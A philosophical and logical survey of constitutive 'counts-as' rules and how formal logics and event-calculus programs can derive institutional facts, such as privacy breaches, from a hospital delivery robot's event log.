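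Another objection is that counts-as rules only introduce names. If filming an occupied room without a consent entry counts as intruding, and the policy forbids intruding, the hospital could just forbid filming occupied rooms without a consent entry. The philosopher Frank Hindriks replies by separating the conditions for applying an institutional term from the consequences of applying it, and Sileno and colleagues find this convincing. Bills issued by the Federal Reserve are money in the United States, and money can be exchanged for goods. The word "money" connects the conditions to the consequences, and without the consequences the conditions would have no role in the institution.

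Joining them also saves work. If a hospital recognises five ways of giving consent and has eight norms that mention consent, it needs five counts-as rules and eight norms. Without the word "consent", each norm would have to list all five ways, making forty entries in total, and recognising a sixth way would mean editing all eight norms.

This shows only that the word is convenient. Anscombe's argument gives a better reason to keep it. If no list of circumstances fully replaces "supplying potatoes", then probably none fully replaces "intruding on privacy" either, and a norm that mentions only the list will go wrong in the first case nobody foresaw. A monitor, however, has only the list, so its verdicts would stay the same if a programmer replaced "intrusion" with its conditions everywhere. The objection is therefore right about the monitor but wrong about the policy the monitor is meant to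 apply.

Searle thinks that institutional facts exist only because people accept them, although statements about them can be objectively true. For example, it is not just somebody's opinion that a piece of paper is a $20 bill. The agent under judgement need not be one of the people whose acceptance makes a counts-as rule hold. As Sileno and colleagues note, thieves do not intend their acts to qualify as theft, but the acts qualify anyway. So the robot can intrude on a patient's privacy whether or not it can accept a rule.

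An action is harder to judge when the written rule and the practice diverge. The legal philosopher Corrado Roversi, whom Sileno and colleagues cite, distinguishes the rule-realist view, that constitutive rules exist only as part of the practice in which people use them, from the rule-positivist view, that they can exist before the practice and independently of it. He thinks the rule-positivist view comes more easily to most legal scholars. Suppose the hospital's policy recognises only signed consent, but nurses and patients have treated a nod as enough for years. If the patient in room 12 nodded, the robot intruded according to the written policy but not according to the practice. An auditor will probably prefer the written policy because it is easier to cite, but the patient may be surprised to hear that the robot intruded. The auditor should at least state in the verdict which version of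 the rule they applied.

### From a promise to an "ought"

Counts-as rules so far lead only from one description to another. Whether they can also lead to a conclusion about what an agent ought to do is a harder question, because a tradition that goes back to Hume holds that statements of fact alone never entail an "ought". Searle offered a counterexample in 1964. It has five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
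2. Jones has promised to pay. This follows if saying those words under certain conditions is making a promise, and if the conditions held.
3. Jones has undertaken an obligation to pay. Searle takes this to follow from the meaning of "promise".
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay. This follows if other things are equal, for instance if Smith has not released him.
5. Jones ought to pay. This follows if, again, other things are equal, and no other consideration, such as an earlier obligation, overrides this one.

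Searle argues that none of the extra premises is a value judgement. The premise about the words describes English usage. The conditions are matters of fact, for example that both men speak English and that Jones is not acting in a play. The links between promising, obligation and "ought" are true by definition.

"Other things are equal" looks more like a value judgement. Searle replies that the phrase requires only that nobody can in fact give a reason against the obligation, and that sometimes there is no such reason to evaluate. He adds that the phrase could be moved into the conclusion, since "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" would still be an "ought" that follows from facts.

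Critics attacked different steps. Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, challenged the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. Sikora (1975), in *Facts, Promising and Obligation*, agreed that a promise creates at least a provisional obligation, but denied that facts alone can establish that somebody made a promise.

Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, also objects to the move from 1 to 2, arguing that people can use the word "promise" in two ways. An observer can report that Jones did what people who accept the institution call promising. A participant who says simply that Jones promised thereby accepts the institution and its norm that promises bind. The facts about Jones's words support the observer's report but not the participant's statement, and the "ought" follows only from the latter. Flew compares "promise" to words like "infidel". Whether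 somebody meets the conditions for being an infidel may be a plain matter of fact, but a person who rejects the attitude behind the word will speak of "what they call an infidel" and draw no conclusion about how to treat anyone.

Searle had considered a version of this objection, in which an anthropologist concludes only that according to these people Jones ought to pay. He answered that this weaker argument does not make the stronger one invalid. He also thought that "Ought one to keep one's promises?", asked inside the institution of promising, is as empty as "Are triangles three-sided?", whereas "Ought we to have promising at all?" is a real question about the institution. Flew grants that the weaker argument does not by itself refute the stronger one. He objects that the stronger one works only for somebody who has already accepted the institution, and that describing what Jones said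 does not amount to accepting it.

In *The Background of Constitutive Rules*, William Butchard and Robert D'Amico defend Searle by arguing that people's normative attitudes, which are themselves natural facts, constitute institutional obligations. The editors of the same collection cite a point from Dolores Miller that supports Searle's critics. Miller observes that the concept of obligation is logically independent of promising, so the institution of promising draws on a normative idea that it did not create.

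Flew's objection is hard to get around when judging agents, because promising is an unusually favourable example. Flew says that no tolerable social life could do without promising, but that isn't true of every policy a company gives its software. Suppose a retailer instructs its customer-service agent to refuse every refund request the first time, however justified, and the agent grants one. The log and the policy show that the agent broke the rule, but few people outside the company would conclude that it ought to have refused.

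### A violation according to which system?

An evaluator can avoid the dispute by drawing a more modest conclusion. The privacy officer can conclude that "the robot violated a prohibition according to system S", where S is the hospital's privacy policy as it stood that night, rather than that "the robot ought not to have opened the door". This is the anthropologist's kind of statement, which Searle had no use for because it does not challenge Hume's thesis. It is very useful to an auditor, though, because it is a claim about what follows from the trace, the counts-as rules and the norms of S, so even someone who thinks the policy is absurd can check it and get the same result.

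Whether S deserves obedience remains open. John Rawls's paper *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), which Hage discusses, separates the justification of a practice from the justification of an act that falls under it. A court justifies punishing a thief by citing the law, but the justification for the law itself may be its good consequences. Applying the law correctly doesn't show that it has those consequences. Likewise, a year of logs could show that the robot broke the privacy policy every night without showing that the policy is any good. The logs might even count against the policy, if each violation was a response to a patient's call for help.

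A relative verdict therefore gives a reason to punish someone or change the robot only once somebody takes S as a standard. The hospital does this when it appoints an officer to enforce its policy. A patient who sues would probably rely on the law instead, and the same door opening might violate the policy but not the law, or the reverse.

Two systems of norms can also require opposite actions. Suppose a fire alarm was sounding at 02:13 and the fire rules required the robot to open every bedroom door. The robot then violated the privacy policy and fulfilled the fire rules by opening the door. These two verdicts are compatible, but "it ought to have opened the door" and "it ought to have kept the door shut" conflict. If neither system has a rule about which takes priority, someone has to decide, because this can't be determined from the trace.

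Relative verdicts may still require value judgements. If the policy forbids "unreasonable" disturbance of patients, the officer has to decide what is unreasonable by the policy's standards, which may differ from the officer's own. Lawyers do something similar when they advise on foreign law. But two careful officers may read the same policy differently, and then there is no agreed verdict "according to S" until somebody with authority over the policy provides one.

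## The logic of "X counts as Y in context C"

A verdict "according to the hospital's policy" has to follow from the log and the policy's rules, so the privacy officer needs to know what does follow from them. Can the officer chain the hospital's two counts-as rules, from opening an occupied room with the camera on to observing the patient, and from observing without consent to intruding? Does the first rule still apply if the patient had pressed the emergency button, which neither rule mentions? Logicians have given several answers since the 1990s. They disagree mainly about four patterns of inference:

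- **Reflexivity:** p counts as p.
- **Transitivity:** if p counts as q, and q counts as r, then p counts as r.
- **Strengthening of the antecedent:** if p counts as q, then p together with r also counts as q.
- **Weakening of the consequent:** if p counts as q, then p counts as anything that q logically implies, such as "q or r".

All four hold for the "if ... then" of elementary logic, but each can cause trouble with counts-as rules.

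### A conditional tied to an institution

Most later work responds to *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996) by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. They write p ⇒ₛ q for "p counts as q in institution s", meaning that p is enough to guarantee that q holds in s. Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, set out the three axioms for this conditional:

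1. If p counts as q and p counts as r, then p counts as "q and r".
2. If p counts as r and q counts as r, then "p or q" counts as r.
3. If p counts as q and q counts as r, then p counts as r. In symbols, ((p ⇒ₛ q) ∧ (q ⇒ₛ r)) → (p ⇒ₛ r).

The second axiom is useful when a log has gaps. If moving to office a and moving to office e each count as a breach, then moving to one or the other does too. Criado and Such's monitor needs this step when it cannot determine which office a robot entered.

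The third axiom is transitivity, but the other three patterns do not follow from the axioms. An institution whose only rule is that p counts as q satisfies all three axioms, yet in it p does not count as p, "p and r" does not count as q, and p does not count as "q or r".

Sileno and colleagues quote Jones and Sergot's reason for leaving out weakening. An official's words "I pronounce you man and wife" count as a means of guaranteeing that a couple is married. With weakening, the words would also count as a means of guaranteeing that either Nixon is impeached or the couple is married, which is a bizarre conclusion.

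A second operator, Dₛ, covers everything that holds according to the institution's logical, causal or normative constraints. The formula (p ⇒ₛ q) → Dₛ(p → q) links the two operators. The reverse does not hold. For example, according to the hospital's constraints, if a patient is in room 12 then the room is not empty, but this follows from logic rather than from a hospital rule.

A log entry alone does not establish an institutional fact. The log supplies p, but deriving Dₛq from Dₛ(p → q) requires Dₛp. The evaluator therefore also has to assume that if p counts as q and p is true, then q holds according to s. This assumption may not hold for every institution. A hospital might give spoken consent no standing until a nurse has recorded it, in which case the truth of p would not be enough.

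The operator Dₛ also brings back much of what Jones and Sergot kept out of their conditional, because whatever follows logically from what holds according to s also holds according to s. Boella and van der Torre report an objection of this kind by Gelati and colleagues. In an auction, raising a hand counts as making a bid, but not if the person also scratches their head with it. Yet Dₛ(raise and scratch → bid) follows from Dₛ(raise → bid), so the person who scratches their head has still made a bid.

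Adding the exception as another rule makes this worse. If raising a hand and scratching one's head also counts as *not* bidding, the two rules together imply that, in the context of the auction, nobody ever does both. An auditor with a video of somebody doing both would have inconsistent premises.

### Power, permission and physical ability

Jones and Sergot wanted their conditional mainly to describe institutional power, the capacity to change institutional facts. They use an operator Eᵢ, where Eᵢp means that agent i brings it about that p. The formula Eᵢp ⇒ₛ Eᵢq means that i's bringing about p counts in s as i's bringing about q. For example, a priest has the power to marry a couple if certain gestures by the priest count as marrying them.

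Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, give an example that distinguishes institutional power from physical ability and permission. Two farmers draw water from three basins, one of which supplies a town with drinking water. A farmer whose field is connected to that basin can physically pump from it, with or without permission. When a police officer puts up a prohibition sign there, the farmers lose their permission to pump from it. A farmer may be just as able to hammer a sign into the ground, but putting up the sign counts as prohibiting pumping only when it is done by someone acting in the role of police officer.

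Power is also distinct from permission, as Sergot notes in a survey of normative positions. If the officer had orders to put up no more signs, putting one up would break those orders but still close the basin to the farmers.

The distinction matters when a log contains an entry by a person. Suppose that at 01:50 someone typed a consent entry for room 12. The officer can ask whether that person was able to open the form, whether they were allowed to, and whether their entry counts as recording the patient's consent. Only the last question decides whether the robot had consent. A visitor at an unlocked terminal could produce an entry that looks valid but doesn't count as consent. A nurse who recorded the patient's wishes after the end of a shift may have broken a staff rule, yet the consent may be valid. The officer can't tell these cases apart if the log stores user names but not the roles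 people held at the time.

Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Sileno and colleagues divide what the law specifies about a power more finely, into who qualifies to use it, how they must use it, and what it covers. For the consent entry, the officer would check that a nurse on that ward made it, that the nurse used the right form, and that the form covers cameras and not just, say, blood tests. If any of these checks fails, the entry is only an attempt to use the power. *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, by Governatori and Rotolo, has a separate operator for attempts, which need not succeed. For example, raising a hand at an auction is an attempt to bid, and the auction's rules determine whether it succeeds.

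### Three kinds of classification

Jones and Sergot treat "counts as" as a basic notion and give axioms for it. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008) instead define it in *The many faces of counts-as*, starting from the idea that a counts-as statement classifies things. The paper develops work they had been publishing since 2005 and distinguishes three readings of the same statement.

The definitions use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Write [s]p for "p is true in every world that fits institution s", [−s]p for "p is true in every world that does not fit s", and [∀]p for "p is true in every world". Write Γ for the rules that define s, joined by "and". The three readings of "p counts as q in s" are then:

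- **Contextual classification:** [s](p → q). In every world that fits s, if p is true then q is true.
- **Proper classification:** [s](p → q) ∧ ¬[∀](p → q). The same holds, and there is some world in which p is true and q is not. The link therefore depends on s.
- **Constitution:** [s]Γ ∧ [−s]¬Γ ∧ ¬[∀](p → q), where p → q is one of the rules in Γ. All the rules hold in every world that fits s, at least one of them fails in every other world, and p → q is not true everywhere.

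Sileno and colleagues give an example from Grossi's doctoral thesis. The regulations say that conveyances for people or goods count as vehicles, which is a constitutive rule. Bicycles are conveyances for people or goods everywhere, whatever the regulations say, so they count as vehicles under the regulations. This conclusion is a proper classification, and it can be true even if the regulations never mention bicycles. If the regulations also ban vehicles from parks, the ban covers bicycles.

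This lets the privacy officer label the steps behind a verdict. Suppose a robot supplier disputes that a rule covers bicycles, or cameras with the lens cap on. The dispute may be about the rule's wording, which only the hospital can change, or about a general fact, on which anyone can offer evidence.

All four patterns of inference hold for contextual classification because it is the ordinary conditional inside [s]. Reflexivity always fails for proper classification, which excludes conditionals that are true in every world, such as "if p then p". The other three patterns fail only when their conclusion would be such a conditional. For example, if p counts as q and q counts as p, transitivity would give "p counts as p".

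The test for proper classification excludes trivial results but not bizarre ones. "If the official pronounces the words, then the couple is married or Nixon is impeached" is not true in every world, so it passes. So does "if someone raises a hand and scratches their head, they have bid".

None of the four patterns is valid under constitution, because a statement derived through them need not be one of the listed rules. But constitution covers only what the rulebook contains, not what follows from it. To apply the rulebook to last night's log, the officer has to go back to contextual classification and accept all four patterns.

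### What each pattern does to a log

Weakening gives events a status that nobody assigned them. Governatori and Rotolo object that if making a bid is an institutional fact, "making a bid or drinking some water" should not become one too. In the hospital, if opening the door counts as an intrusion, weakening makes it count as "an intrusion or a theft". The disjunction is true, so it does not by itself condemn an innocent agent. But an officer who searches the log for every event with some status under the theft rules would get the door opening, along with every other event that counts as anything.

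Strengthening does more harm, because it makes exceptions impossible, so no further log entry could change the verdict. If opening an occupied room with the camera on counts as an intrusion, then by strengthening it still counts as one when the patient has called for help, when staff are filming a training video, or when the patient has given written consent.

Transitivity is harder to do without, since institutional facts build on other facts. It fails when a case covered by one rule is an exception to the next. Suppose a technician tests the bedside buttons every week. Pressing a button during the test counts as an emergency call, because otherwise the test would not show that the system works. An emergency call counts as consent to enter. Under unrestricted transitivity, the technician's test then counts as the patient's consent, and a robot that went in and filmed is cleared.

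Boella and van der Torre reject reflexivity, the principle that "A counts as A", because brute facts and legal categories are different kinds of thing. They compare institutional terms to abstract data types in programming, which hide how a program stores its data. If "door 12 opened" counted as an institutional fact, the policy's norms could refer directly to doors, and replacing the doors with curtains would mean rewriting the norms.

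A logician also has to be careful about which patterns to combine, because reflexivity, weakening and transitivity together produce strengthening. The derivation is short:

1. "The robot opened the room and the patient had called" counts as itself, by reflexivity.
2. It therefore counts as "the robot opened the room", by weakening, since a conjunction implies each of its parts.
3. Opening the room counts as an intrusion, by the hospital's rule.
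4. So opening the room after the patient had called counts as an intrusion, by transitivity.

Anyone who wants rules with exceptions has to give up or restrict at least one of the three. Jones and Sergot keep transitivity and drop the other two. Artosi and colleagues, whose work Boella and van der Torre discuss, criticise transitivity. They keep reflexivity and use a more cautious form of chaining, in which p counts as r if p counts as q and "p *and* q" counts as r. In the example of the technician's button, the officer would have to ask whether an emergency call made *by pressing a button during a test* counts as consent, and it doesn't.

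### Letting one rule override another

Boella and van der Torre retain strengthening and handle exceptions by ranking the rules. They avoid reflexivity by using input/output logic, in which a set of rules takes facts as input and returns conclusions, without automatically including the input among them.

In their example, a fenced field counts as property under one rule, but under a higher-ranked rule a fenced field by a river does not. Both rules apply to a fenced field by a river, and they contradict each other. The method finds the largest sets of rules that give a consistent result, here one set for each rule, and picks the set with the higher rank, so the field is not property.

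Keeping brute facts out of the output has a small drawback. Applying a ban on entering property requires both the institutional fact that the field is property and the brute fact that somebody walked in. Boella and van der Torre therefore have to add the brute facts back to the institutional ones before they apply the norms.

They also show that the rules could omit the word "property" by forbidding entry to fenced fields and permitting it near rivers. The same acts would still be violations. But the two designs would differ if the village taxed property, because only the rule that a riverside field is not property would exempt its owner from the tax.

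Boella and van der Torre allow only simple statements and their negations as outputs, so weakening cannot produce the unwanted conclusion "property or theft". Fuller versions of input/output logic allow complex outputs and have a rule for weakening them, which would make that conclusion possible again.

Governatori and Rotolo build exceptions into the rules themselves, using Defeasible Logic. This framework has strict rules, defeasible rules and "defeaters", along with a ranking of the rules. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. In an auction, for example, scratching one's head might work this way, leaving it open whether the person meant to bid.

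In Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, an abstract example with four defeasible rules shows how the ranking works. It fits the hospital as follows:

1. Opening an occupied room with the camera on counts as an intrusion.
2. Carrying medicine counts as routine care.
3. Opening an occupied room with the camera on after an emergency call does not count as an intrusion.
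4. Routine care does not count as an intrusion.

Rule 3 outranks rule 1, and rule 1 outranks rule 4. The log shows that the robot opened an occupied room with its camera on while carrying medicine. To prove an intrusion, the officer needs a rule that supports that conclusion and applies, and rule 1 does both. The officer must also show that every rule against the conclusion either fails to apply or loses to a stronger rule that does apply. Rule 3 does not apply because the log contains no emergency call. Rule 4 applies, since rule 2 makes the delivery routine care, but rule 1 outranks it. A strict rule against the conclusion would have settled the matter, but there is none, so the robot intruded.

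If someone then finds a call logged at 02:12, rule 3 applies and overrides rule 1, and the officer can prove that there was no intrusion. If the hospital had never ranked rules 1 and 3, the officer could prove neither conclusion, which is sensible because the policy would have left the case unsettled.

Working out every conclusion takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, so the method is practical for long policies. Someone with authority over the policy must supply the ranking. The log must also be complete, because the procedure treats an unrecorded emergency call as unproved.

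The logic behind these rules includes reflexivity. In earlier work with colleagues, Governatori and Rotolo defined counts-as more narrowly, using Dₛ for institutional facts only. On that definition, p counts as q in s if p normally leads to Dₛq and so does Dₛp. "Door 12 opened" then does not automatically count as itself, because the door's opening need not lead to any institutional fact. They dropped Dₛ from the computational version because they needed it mainly to compare several institutions. An officer who has to apply both the privacy policy and the fire rules to the same log would probably want to restore Dₛ.

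### Separating counts-as from causation

None of these logics describes how an institutional fact can depend on a physical effect that the log does not record. Herzig and colleagues address this by representing causation separately from counts-as, building on Goldman's distinction between causal and conventional generation. In their logic, an action makes a fact true or false. One relation links physical actions to the physical actions they cause. A second relation, for counts-as, links an action to an institutional action and depends on the agent's role.

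Causation and "counts as" are linked by a principle of mixed transitivity. If one action causes a second, and the second counts as a third when someone in a certain role performs it, then the first also counts as the third in that role. For example, if opening the door causes the patient to wake, and waking a patient counts as a disturbance when a delivery robot does it, then opening the door counts as a disturbance when the robot does it. The log only needs to record the door opening, and the officer can see that the first premise needs medical evidence and the second needs the policy.

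Herzig and colleagues do not require counts-as to be transitive. When an agent acts, their logic adds only the institutional facts that its physical action counts as directly. If a move counts as checkmate and checkmate counts as winning, making the move does not win the game unless the modeller adds a rule linking the move directly to the win.

Exceptions are also hard to express because the only context is the agent's role. Whether opening a door counts as observing someone cannot depend on whether the camera is on, unless the modeller treats "opening the door with the camera on" as a single action. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that both relations are fixed. In the model, disconnecting a wire cannot stop a switch from turning on the light, and the hospital cannot change its policy halfway through the night.

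The table compares the accounts. "By default" means that the pattern holds unless an exception or a stronger rule blocks it.

| Account | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Strengthening | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Sergot | no | yes | no | no |
| Grossi and colleagues: contextual classification | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Grossi and colleagues: proper classification | no | unless the result is true in every world | unless the result is true in every world | unless the result is true in every world |
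| Grossi and colleagues: constitution | no | no | no | no |
| Boella and van der Torre | no | by default | by default | not expressible |
| Governatori and Rotolo, computational version | yes | by default | by default | not expressible |
| Herzig and colleagues | allowed for institutional actions, not required | only from causation to counts-as | not expressible | not expressible |

The two accounts with "by default" in the table seem the most useful for judging a log, because officers need to chain rules and allow exceptions. The definitions of Grossi and colleagues are better for explaining a verdict, since they show which steps come from the rulebook.

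### Particular contexts and kinds of context

These accounts all attach counts-as to an institution or a role, whereas Searle's formula mentions a context. Yamada (2019), in *Count-as Conditionals in Channel Theory*, argues that "context" can mean a particular occasion or a kind of occasion, and that whether counts-as is transitive depends on which sense is meant.

Yamada takes an example from Searle in which making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as entering into a contract, and entering into the contract counts as getting married. At a particular wedding all three rules hold, so making the noises counts as getting married. But the rules apply to different kinds of occasion. Making the noises counts as uttering an English sentence almost anywhere, including at a rehearsal, where nobody gets married.

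Jones and Sergot avoid the difficulty by keeping the institution fixed throughout, but an officer reading a policy may have to combine rules that hold in different contexts. Suppose that, everywhere in the hospital, opening an occupied room with the camera on counts as observing the patient, but that observing a patient without consent counts as intruding only on general wards. An officer who chains these rules without checking where the second applies will wrongly find an intrusion in intensive care, where the hospital deliberately monitors patients by camera all night. Each rule has to apply in the context of the logged event, so the log needs to show what kind of ward room 12 is on.

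Yamada's solution uses channel theory, a theory of information by Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman that describes particular things and their types separately. A regularity can hold for all the normal cases in one classification and fail in a wider one. For example, when a sergeant says "Clean this room" to a private, the words count as a command. If the classification also includes privates who say this to sergeants, the rule fails unless it includes the condition that the speaker has authority.

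Similarly, the rule "if a torch's switch is on, the bulb lights" holds when we consider only torches with working batteries. Strengthening the antecedent would give "if the switch is on and the battery is dead, the bulb lights", which is false. Asking about the battery brings torches with dead batteries into the discussion, so the rule needs the further condition that the battery works.

Yamada's account explains why people can rely on a short rule most of the time and still accept exceptions. It does not give a complete list of conditions, and Yamada accepts that even the longer rule may depend on background conditions nobody has identified, much as Anscombe argued about the grocer. Alcaraz's 2026 thesis uses a simpler version of the same remedy, writing conditions directly into counts-as rules, and those conditions may also be incomplete.

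### Neither a conditional nor a cause

Sileno and colleagues doubt that a conditional between states of affairs can express every counts-as rule. A conditional works for "bicycles count as vehicles", because a thing is a vehicle for as long as it is a bicycle. It does not work for "raising a hand counts as making a bid", because the bid remains after the bidder's hand comes down. If the rule said only that there is a bid whenever a hand is up, the bid would disappear before the auctioneer could accept it.

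The same mistake would make the hospital's audit miss a breach. Suppose a programmer writes that the robot is in breach whenever the door is open and the camera is on. If the door closes at 02:14, an officer who asks the program at 08:00 whether the robot is in breach gets the answer "no". The programmer has to write instead that the *event* of opening the door creates a breach, which stays on the record until something removes it.

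Sileno and colleagues model this with Petri nets, diagrams in which events move tokens between places. Raising a hand puts a token in the place for bids, and lowering the hand does not remove the token. They combine the nets with ordinary logical rules for classifications that do not change, such as the one about bicycles.

Sileno and colleagues argue that counts-as is not causation either, although a Petri net looks like a picture of causes and effects. Causes and their effects belong to the same level of reality, whereas a raised hand and a bid belong to different levels. They compare counts-as to the relation between a painting and its beauty. The paint does not cause the beauty the way a match causes a fire, and it does not define the beauty.

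They propose that institutional facts *supervene* on brute facts, meaning that institutional facts cannot differ unless some brute facts differ too. The officer can use this to check verdicts for consistency. If two nights have identical logs but the robot was found to have intruded on only one, either one verdict is wrong or the nights differed in some way that the logs do not record, such as a patient's nod.

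Supervenience requires only that there be *some* difference, so the officer still needs the rules to decide what a particular entry counts as. Rotolo analyses normative supervenience using possible worlds, and points out that "This piece of paper counts as a five euro bill" can be normative without stating any obligation, because it presupposes an institution that guides behaviour.

Sileno and colleagues present supervenience as an initial direction and leave open how it would account for rule changes. Suppose the hospital amends its policy at midnight so that opening an occupied room with the camera on no longer counts as observing the patient. The robot opens door 12 at 23:50 and again at 00:10, in the same way, but only the first opening counts as observing. Supervenience still holds if the brute facts include the signing of the amendment, but that happened in an office, not on the ward.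 The officer therefore needs a dated history of the policy as well as the robot's log.

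## Computing institutional facts from a log of events

A program can apply counts-as rules to a log by reading the events in order and listing the facts that hold after each one. The programmer has to decide what makes a fact start and stop holding, and which version of the rules applies to each event.

### One layer for events and another for norms

*Making Norms Concrete* (Huib Aldewereld and colleagues, 2010) arranges counts-as rules in two layers. Rules in the lower layer specify which events count as which institutional facts. Rules in the upper layer specify which institutional facts count as fulfilling or violating a norm, and so in effect define the norm by what breaks it.

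An example comes from crisis management in the Netherlands, where somebody has to inform a superior and does so by saying "ok". In the lower layer, saying "ok" counts as informing the superior, which in the upper layer counts as fulfilling the norm. When the context changes so that communication has to be traceable, the "ok" still counts as informing the superior, but it no longer fulfils the norm because it leaves no record.

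What an event means (the lower layer) is kept separate from what a norm demands (the upper layer) because the two can change independently. A programmer needs to edit only the lower layer if the crisis team adopts a new code word, and only the upper layer if a regulator starts to require traceable messages. A single rule, "saying 'ok' counts as fulfilling the duty to inform", would be shorter, but it would need editing after either change.

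One could also handle the change in the lower layer, by ruling that an untraceable "ok" does not count as informing anyone, but this would give wrong results for other norms. Suppose another norm obliges a superior to act once informed. The program would conclude that a superior who heard the "ok" had no duty to act, because nobody had informed them. With two layers, the program can find both that the superior was informed and that the subordinate broke the rule on traceable messages.

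Running the layers one after the other is safe only if both rules hold in the context of the event, because counts-as is not reliably transitive across contexts. Alvarez-Napagao, a member of the 2010 team, wrote a doctoral thesis on monitoring constitutive rules together with obligations and prohibitions, *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures* (2015).

### Events that start and end facts

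The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for working out what holds at a given time from a list of events. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, use a version designed for fast streams of events, the Run-Time Event Calculus. In its notation, the hospital could define an emergency like this:

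```
initiatedAt(emergency(Room) = true, T)  ← happensAt(pressButton(Room), T)
terminatedAt(emergency(Room) = true, T) ← happensAt(resetButton(Room), T)
```

The emergency holds at time T if some event started it before T and no event has ended it since. Logicians call this persistence "inertia", and it saves the programmer from restating every unchanged fact after every event.

Starting "consent = false" differs from ending "consent = true". The hospital could start "consent = false" when a patient refuses, and end "consent = true" when a consent form expires, which leaves consent with no value. A rule with the condition "not consent = true" loses this difference, because it applies in both cases and also when nobody ever asked the patient.

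In *InstAL*, Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016) describe a language that separates two kinds of event. External events are those somebody observes, such as a door opening. Institutional events exist only under the rules. By a *generation* rule, an external event counts as an institutional one. A *consequence* rule then specifies which facts the institutional event starts or ends.

InstAL also represents power and permission. An event that lacks power has no effect on the institution's facts, whereas an event that lacks permission produces a violation event.

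### The hospital robot's log, event by event

Suppose the hospital adopts five rules:

1. When a nurse on the ward files a consent form, consent holds for that room.
2. When a patient presses the emergency button, an emergency holds in that room until a nurse resets the button.
3. Opening the door of an occupied room with the camera on counts as observing the patient.
4. Observing a patient counts as intruding, unless consent or an emergency holds for the room.
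5. Intruding puts a breach of the privacy policy on record, and no later event removes it.

Rules 1 to 4 belong to the lower layer and rule 5 to the upper one. In InstAL's notation, leaving out the declarations of types, powers and permissions, rules 3 to 5 look like this:

```
openDoor(Robot, Room) generates observe(Robot, Room)
    if cameraOn(Robot), occupied(Room);
observe(Robot, Room) generates intrude(Robot, Room)
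    if not consent(Room), not emergency(Room);
intrude(Robot, Room) initiates breach(Robot, Room);
```

The program also tracks two brute facts, whether the camera is on and whether the room is occupied. At 02:00 a patient is in room 12 and the camera is off.

| Log entry | What it counts as | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05 camera switched on | nothing further | occupied, camera on |
| 02:13 door 12 opened | observing, then intruding | occupied, camera on, breach |
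| 02:15 camera switched off | nothing further | occupied, breach |
| 02:40 consent form filed | recording consent | occupied, breach, consent |

At 08:00 the list contains both a breach and a consent, which is correct under these rules because the consent started 27 minutes after the door opened. But suppose the patient signed the form at 23:30 and the nurse only filed it at 02:40. If the hospital thinks consent should start at the signature, rule 1 should mention the signing, and the program should treat the filed form as a late report of an earlier event. Kouvaras and colleagues point out that the Run-Time Event Calculus can handle events that arrive late. A recalculation would then find consent in force at 02:13 and remove both the intrusion and the breach.

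Now suppose that the patient pressed the emergency button at 02:12, and everything else in the log is the same.

| | No call | Call from room 12 at 02:12 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on at 02:13 | yes | yes |
| Emergency in room 12 at 02:13 | no | yes |
| Robot observed the patient | yes | yes |
| Robot intruded | yes | no |
| Breach on record at 08:00 | yes | no |

The emergency changes only the conclusions from rule 4 onwards. The brute facts stay the same, including the fact that the robot observed the patient. A hospital that would rather acknowledge the intrusion and excuse it can move the emergency exception from rule 4 to rule 5. The fourth row would then read "yes" in both columns.

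The context lasts only as long as the emergency. If a nurse resets the button at 02:20 and the robot opens the door again at 02:25 with its camera on, that is an intrusion. A call from room 14 would make no difference, because rule 2 ties the emergency to one room.

Working through the rules on paper also exposes mistakes in them. If the robot opens the door with its camera off and switches the camera on a second later, rule 3 never applies, and the robot can film the patient without a breach. The hospital needs another rule for switching the camera on while the door of an occupied room is open.

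The precision of the timestamps can also affect the verdict. Suppose the log records times only to the minute and gives 02:13 for both the button and the door. In the event calculus, a fact holds only *after* the event that starts it, so the emergency does not yet hold at 02:13 and the robot is in breach. InstAL requires a strict order of events, so somebody would have to decide which came first. The hospital should log seconds, or at least number the entries.

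### Counts-as rules that events can switch on and off

In *(C+)++*, Sergot (2004) builds counts-as into a language that describes a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. Each step is labelled with the actions performed in it. If actions of type X count as actions of type Y in some state, every step of type X from that state must also be of type Y. As in Jones and Sergot's logic, the reverse does not follow.

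Sergot gives the example of a republic in which a birth counts as acquiring citizenship if either parent is a citizen. The birth makes the parents happy because it is a birth, and it makes the child a citizen because it is an acquisition of citizenship. Treating these as separate actions allows more precise norms. For example, forbidding couples to have a second child does not forbid that child to become a citizen, because the child might be naturalised later.

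The counts-as relation can change from one state to the next. Waving a flag may count as starting a race in one state but not in another, and an action can cause the change. An evaluator could handle the hospital's emergency this way, by having the button press switch off the rule that observing counts as intruding. The verdicts would be the same as with the exception in rule 4, but the list of facts would also show which counts-as rules were in force at each moment, which would help anyone who had to explain the verdict later.

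Sergot's language can also be used when the log is missing facts. The software translates the rules and the log into one logical formula and searches for histories that satisfy it. The privacy officer can ask for a history that fits the log and contains no breach. If there is none, the robot was in breach whatever the log left out. If there is one, for instance a history in which room 12 was empty, the verdict stays undecided, as it does for the monitors of Bulling and colleagues. Sergot warns that the method is not feasible when a log may have any number of gaps of any length, because there are too many combinations to try.

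### When a change of rules is itself lawful

So far the rules have stayed the same all night, even when events switched parts of them on and off, but organisations also amend their rules. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes software agents that can do so while the system is running. The agents share a resource under one set of rules, and only an agent with the necessary power can start a vote on changing them, which it can do at any point. Whether a new rule is in force therefore depends on institutional facts about who proposed it and how, so an evaluator also needs a log of the events involved in changing the rules.

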